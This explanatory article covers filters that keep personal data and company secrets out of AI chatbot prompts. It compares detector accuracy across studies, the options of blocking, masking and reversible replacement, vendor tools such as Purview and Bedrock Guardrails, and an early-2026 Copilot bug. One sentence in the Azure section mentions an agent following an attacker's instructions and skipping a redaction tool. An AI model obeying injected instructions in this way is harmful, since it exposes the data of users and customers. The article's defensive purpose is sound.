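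A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A filter that reads labels doesn't need to understand the content, so it can protect a merger plan that contains no personal data. But the plan has to be labeled first, and a paragraph that an employee copies into a chatbot usually doesn't keep the label.

### How accurate the detectors are

Presidio's measured accuracy varies widely between tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) ran it on 100 tidy synthetic messages and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used conversations between tutors and pupils, and *PIIBench* (2026) combined several public datasets.

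| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy messages | 76% | 89% |
| Messy messages | 74% | 78% |
| Maths tutoring | 25% | 75% |
| *PIIBench* | 15% | 13% |

Precision was low on the tutoring text because Presidio often mistook mathematical notation for personal data. *PIIBench* counts a result as correct only if the detector marks exactly the right characters and gives them the right type, while Zafar and Nowaczyk accept any overlap if the type is right. Their method would count marking only "Maria" in "Maria Lopez" as a success, which is too generous for judging redaction because the surname would stay visible.

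Recall for a single item can also make a detector look safer than it is. The messy messages contain about four personal details each. If Presidio has a 78% chance of finding each one and its errors are independent, it finds all four in only 37% of messages.

Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that a company can run on its own computers. The table shows recall on the messy messages.

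| Type of data | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 100% | 92% |
| Person's name | 95% | 78% |
| Phone number | 76% | 100% |
| Payment card number | 70% | 54% |
| Location | 46% | 47% |

The language model often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers. These count as misses in the test, but an application that masks both types would still hide the number. The mistake matters more if the company blocks one type and only records the other. The model also produced unreadable output for 14 of the 560 messages, and an application would need to treat such output as a failed check.

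Presidio can miss nearly all of the most sensitive details. In *REDACT* (2026), it found 7% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But both of those models are hosted services, so checking a prompt with them would send the details to their providers. The sensitivity grades are uncertain because agreement on them was only slightly better than chance.

#### Privacy Filter and the choice of labels

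OpenAI reports precision of 94% and recall of 98% for Privacy Filter on a large set of synthetic texts, counting each token separately. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, required exact matches and obtained precision of 86% and recall of 85% on a similar set. On synthetic medical questions, recall was 82% but precision fell to 32%, partly because that set labels only details about the person asking the question. A detector that marks the name of the person's mother, for example, loses precision.

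A company can train the detector to follow its own definition. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of the available examples from the collection that includes the medical questions, precision and recall both rose to 96%. Uppala found that an older multilingual model could outperform the unmodified Privacy Filter after training on about 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the language and subject.

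Hsu and Berlin show that changing only the test labels can greatly change a detector's measured recall. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on a public test set, using both its original labels and new ones that a language model had produced from their definitions. For Social Security numbers, the same output from their detector had 92% recall under the new labels and 24% under the old ones.

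Some of the old labels are clearly doubtful. One marks a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", though nothing mentions a passport. But Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on labels made the same way as the new ones, so testing it against the new labels favours it. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of a sample of disputed cases.

The 0.1% limit also applies to each type separately. With 12 types, the detector could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of harmless messages, or 1,200 a day for a company whose staff send 100,000.

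None of these detectors is best for every type of data. *Safer Reasoning Traces* notes that production systems often combine patterns, named-entity recognition and classifiers. Zafar and Nowaczyk's results support this approach, since patterns did better on Social Security numbers and the language model did better on phone numbers.

### Block, mask or replace

Suppose a bank employee asks a chatbot: "Write to Maria Lopez at maria@example.com. We charged card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice and owe her £40." The filter detects the name, the email address and the card number. It can respond in three ways:

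| Response | What the model receives | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | A notice that the prompt contains personal data |
| Mask | "Write to {NAME} at {EMAIL}. We charged card {CARD} twice and owe her £40." | A letter with gaps to fill in |
| Replace reversibly | "Write to Anna Reed at anna@example.org. We charged card 5500 0000 0000 0004 twice and owe her £40." | A finished letter with the real details restored |

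Blocking is the safest of the three if employees give up, but some will try again on a personal phone. Masking lets the work continue, although it can remove information that the model needs. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* gives {NAME} as the replacement for any name. "Maria owes Tom money" would become "{NAME} owes {NAME} money". Numbered tags such as [NAME-1], which AWS shows in an announcement of the feature, can distinguish the two people.

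A filter can also mask only what the task doesn't require. The model doesn't need a card number to write an apology, but it needs an address to find the nearest branch. *PII-Bench* (2026) tests whether systems can make this distinction.

Reversible replacement gives the employee the most useful result. The software keeps a table that links each invented detail to the real one, and uses it to restore the real details in the model's answer. The table contains confidential data, so it has to stay inside the company. Replacement can also distort an answer. If the software changes a date of birth, the model may calculate the wrong age, and restoring the date won't correct the age. Restoration can also fail, for instance if the model shortens the invented name "Anna Reed" to "Annie".

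*SurrogateShield* (2026) tested this method on 1,124 prompts. No known personal detail reached the model, and no invented detail remained in the answers. With a sample of that size, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Real prompts may also be harder than the test prompts.

### What current tools cover

#### Microsoft Purview for Copilot

Companies can apply two kinds of Purview rule to Copilot. A prompt rule checks prompts for types of data such as passport numbers, or types the company defines. It can stop Copilot from answering, or only from searching the web. A label rule keeps Copilot from using the contents of files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels.

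Microsoft lists several gaps. Prompt rules check only typed text, so an employee could still upload a list of card numbers as a spreadsheet. Label rules cover files in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. A protected file can still appear in the answer's citations, where a title such as "Closing the Leeds office" would reveal the secret. Changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

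The prompt rules entered preview in November 2025, according to Office365ITPros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025). Microsoft has since announced their general release, though its guide still calls them a preview. The default policy starts in simulation mode, which Microsoft says only logs events, so it won't block leaks unless the company changes this setting.

#### Azure and Amazon Bedrock

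Azure's preview filter for personal data can report, block or redact what it detects. Microsoft says the filter checks the model's answers, so it wouldn't stop an employee from putting a customer's details in a prompt. Microsoft also offers redaction as a tool that agents can call. The tool is weaker than a filter that always runs, because an agent following an attacker's instructions may never call it.

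Bedrock Guardrails, the filter in Amazon's platform for running AI models, recognises 31 built-in types of data and any patterns the customer adds. It can block, mask or only report each type, with different settings for prompts and answers. But it doesn't check the data that a model sends to a tool or the results that come back. In Amazon's example, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the filter leaves the address unmasked. An agent's developer therefore has to add another check for data passing to and from tools.

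Bedrock's masking also doesn't apply to logs. If a company has switched on logging of model requests, the log keeps the original prompt. The filter's report also contains the original detail so that the application can use it. Saving these reports would cause the same problem as saving the `checked_text` field from OpenAI's Guardrails library.

#### Google, TrueFoundry and Presidio

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers. TrueFoundry's *PII/PHI Detection Guardrail* lists it among the outside services that customers can connect to the company's gateway for AI traffic. TrueFoundry's built-in filter, which uses Azure's detector, also covers agents' tool calls.

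Developers can run Presidio on their own servers and add detectors for their own types of data, such as a bank's internal customer numbers. It can also redact text in images. Microsoft's *Presidio* page warns that the tool is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information.

### The Copilot error of early 2026

A correct sensitivity label doesn't prevent a leak if the software doesn't enforce it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that on January 21, 2026, customers raised the problem that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their companies had set Purview rules to prevent this. In a notice on February 3, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by February 10.

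Microsoft said the Copilot error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. TahawulTech reports that the notice about the error also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which told BBC News that no patient information had been exposed. By these accounts, employees saw summaries of emails from their own folders, which is much less serious than a leak to outsiders.

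The companies had still asked Microsoft to keep those emails out of Copilot. One reason to keep them out is that an employee can paste a summary into another document without the original label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably include whole threads, so Copilot may have summarised other people's messages too.

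Companies can test for this kind of failure without waiting for a notice. Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot declined to disclose the message's contents. A company could put a similar message in every folder and repeat the question after each software update.

### Secrets in ordinary words

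Suppose a bank employee types, "Help me explain why we're closing the Leeds office in March." If the closure is still secret, this sentence could be more damaging than a leaked phone number, though it becomes harmless once the bank announces the closure. Identifier matching would miss the sentence because it contains no identifier, and document fingerprints and labels don't apply because the employee wrote it from memory.

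A bank that wants to keep the planned closure of its Leeds office secret could add "Leeds office" to a blocklist, but that would also block questions about the office's opening hours. A project code name works better because people rarely use it for anything else, but only if employees include it in their prompts. A classifier that reads a written policy could look for discussion of any unannounced closure. It would still have to guess whether the Leeds closure was public, unless the bank gave it a list of secrets, which the bank would also have to protect.

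For secrets like this, the bank has to rely mainly on controls that don't inspect the text. It can limit how many people know about the closure and give staff an approved chatbot whose provider has agreed not to keep their prompts or train on them. The employee's question would still reach the provider, but under terms the bank has chosen.
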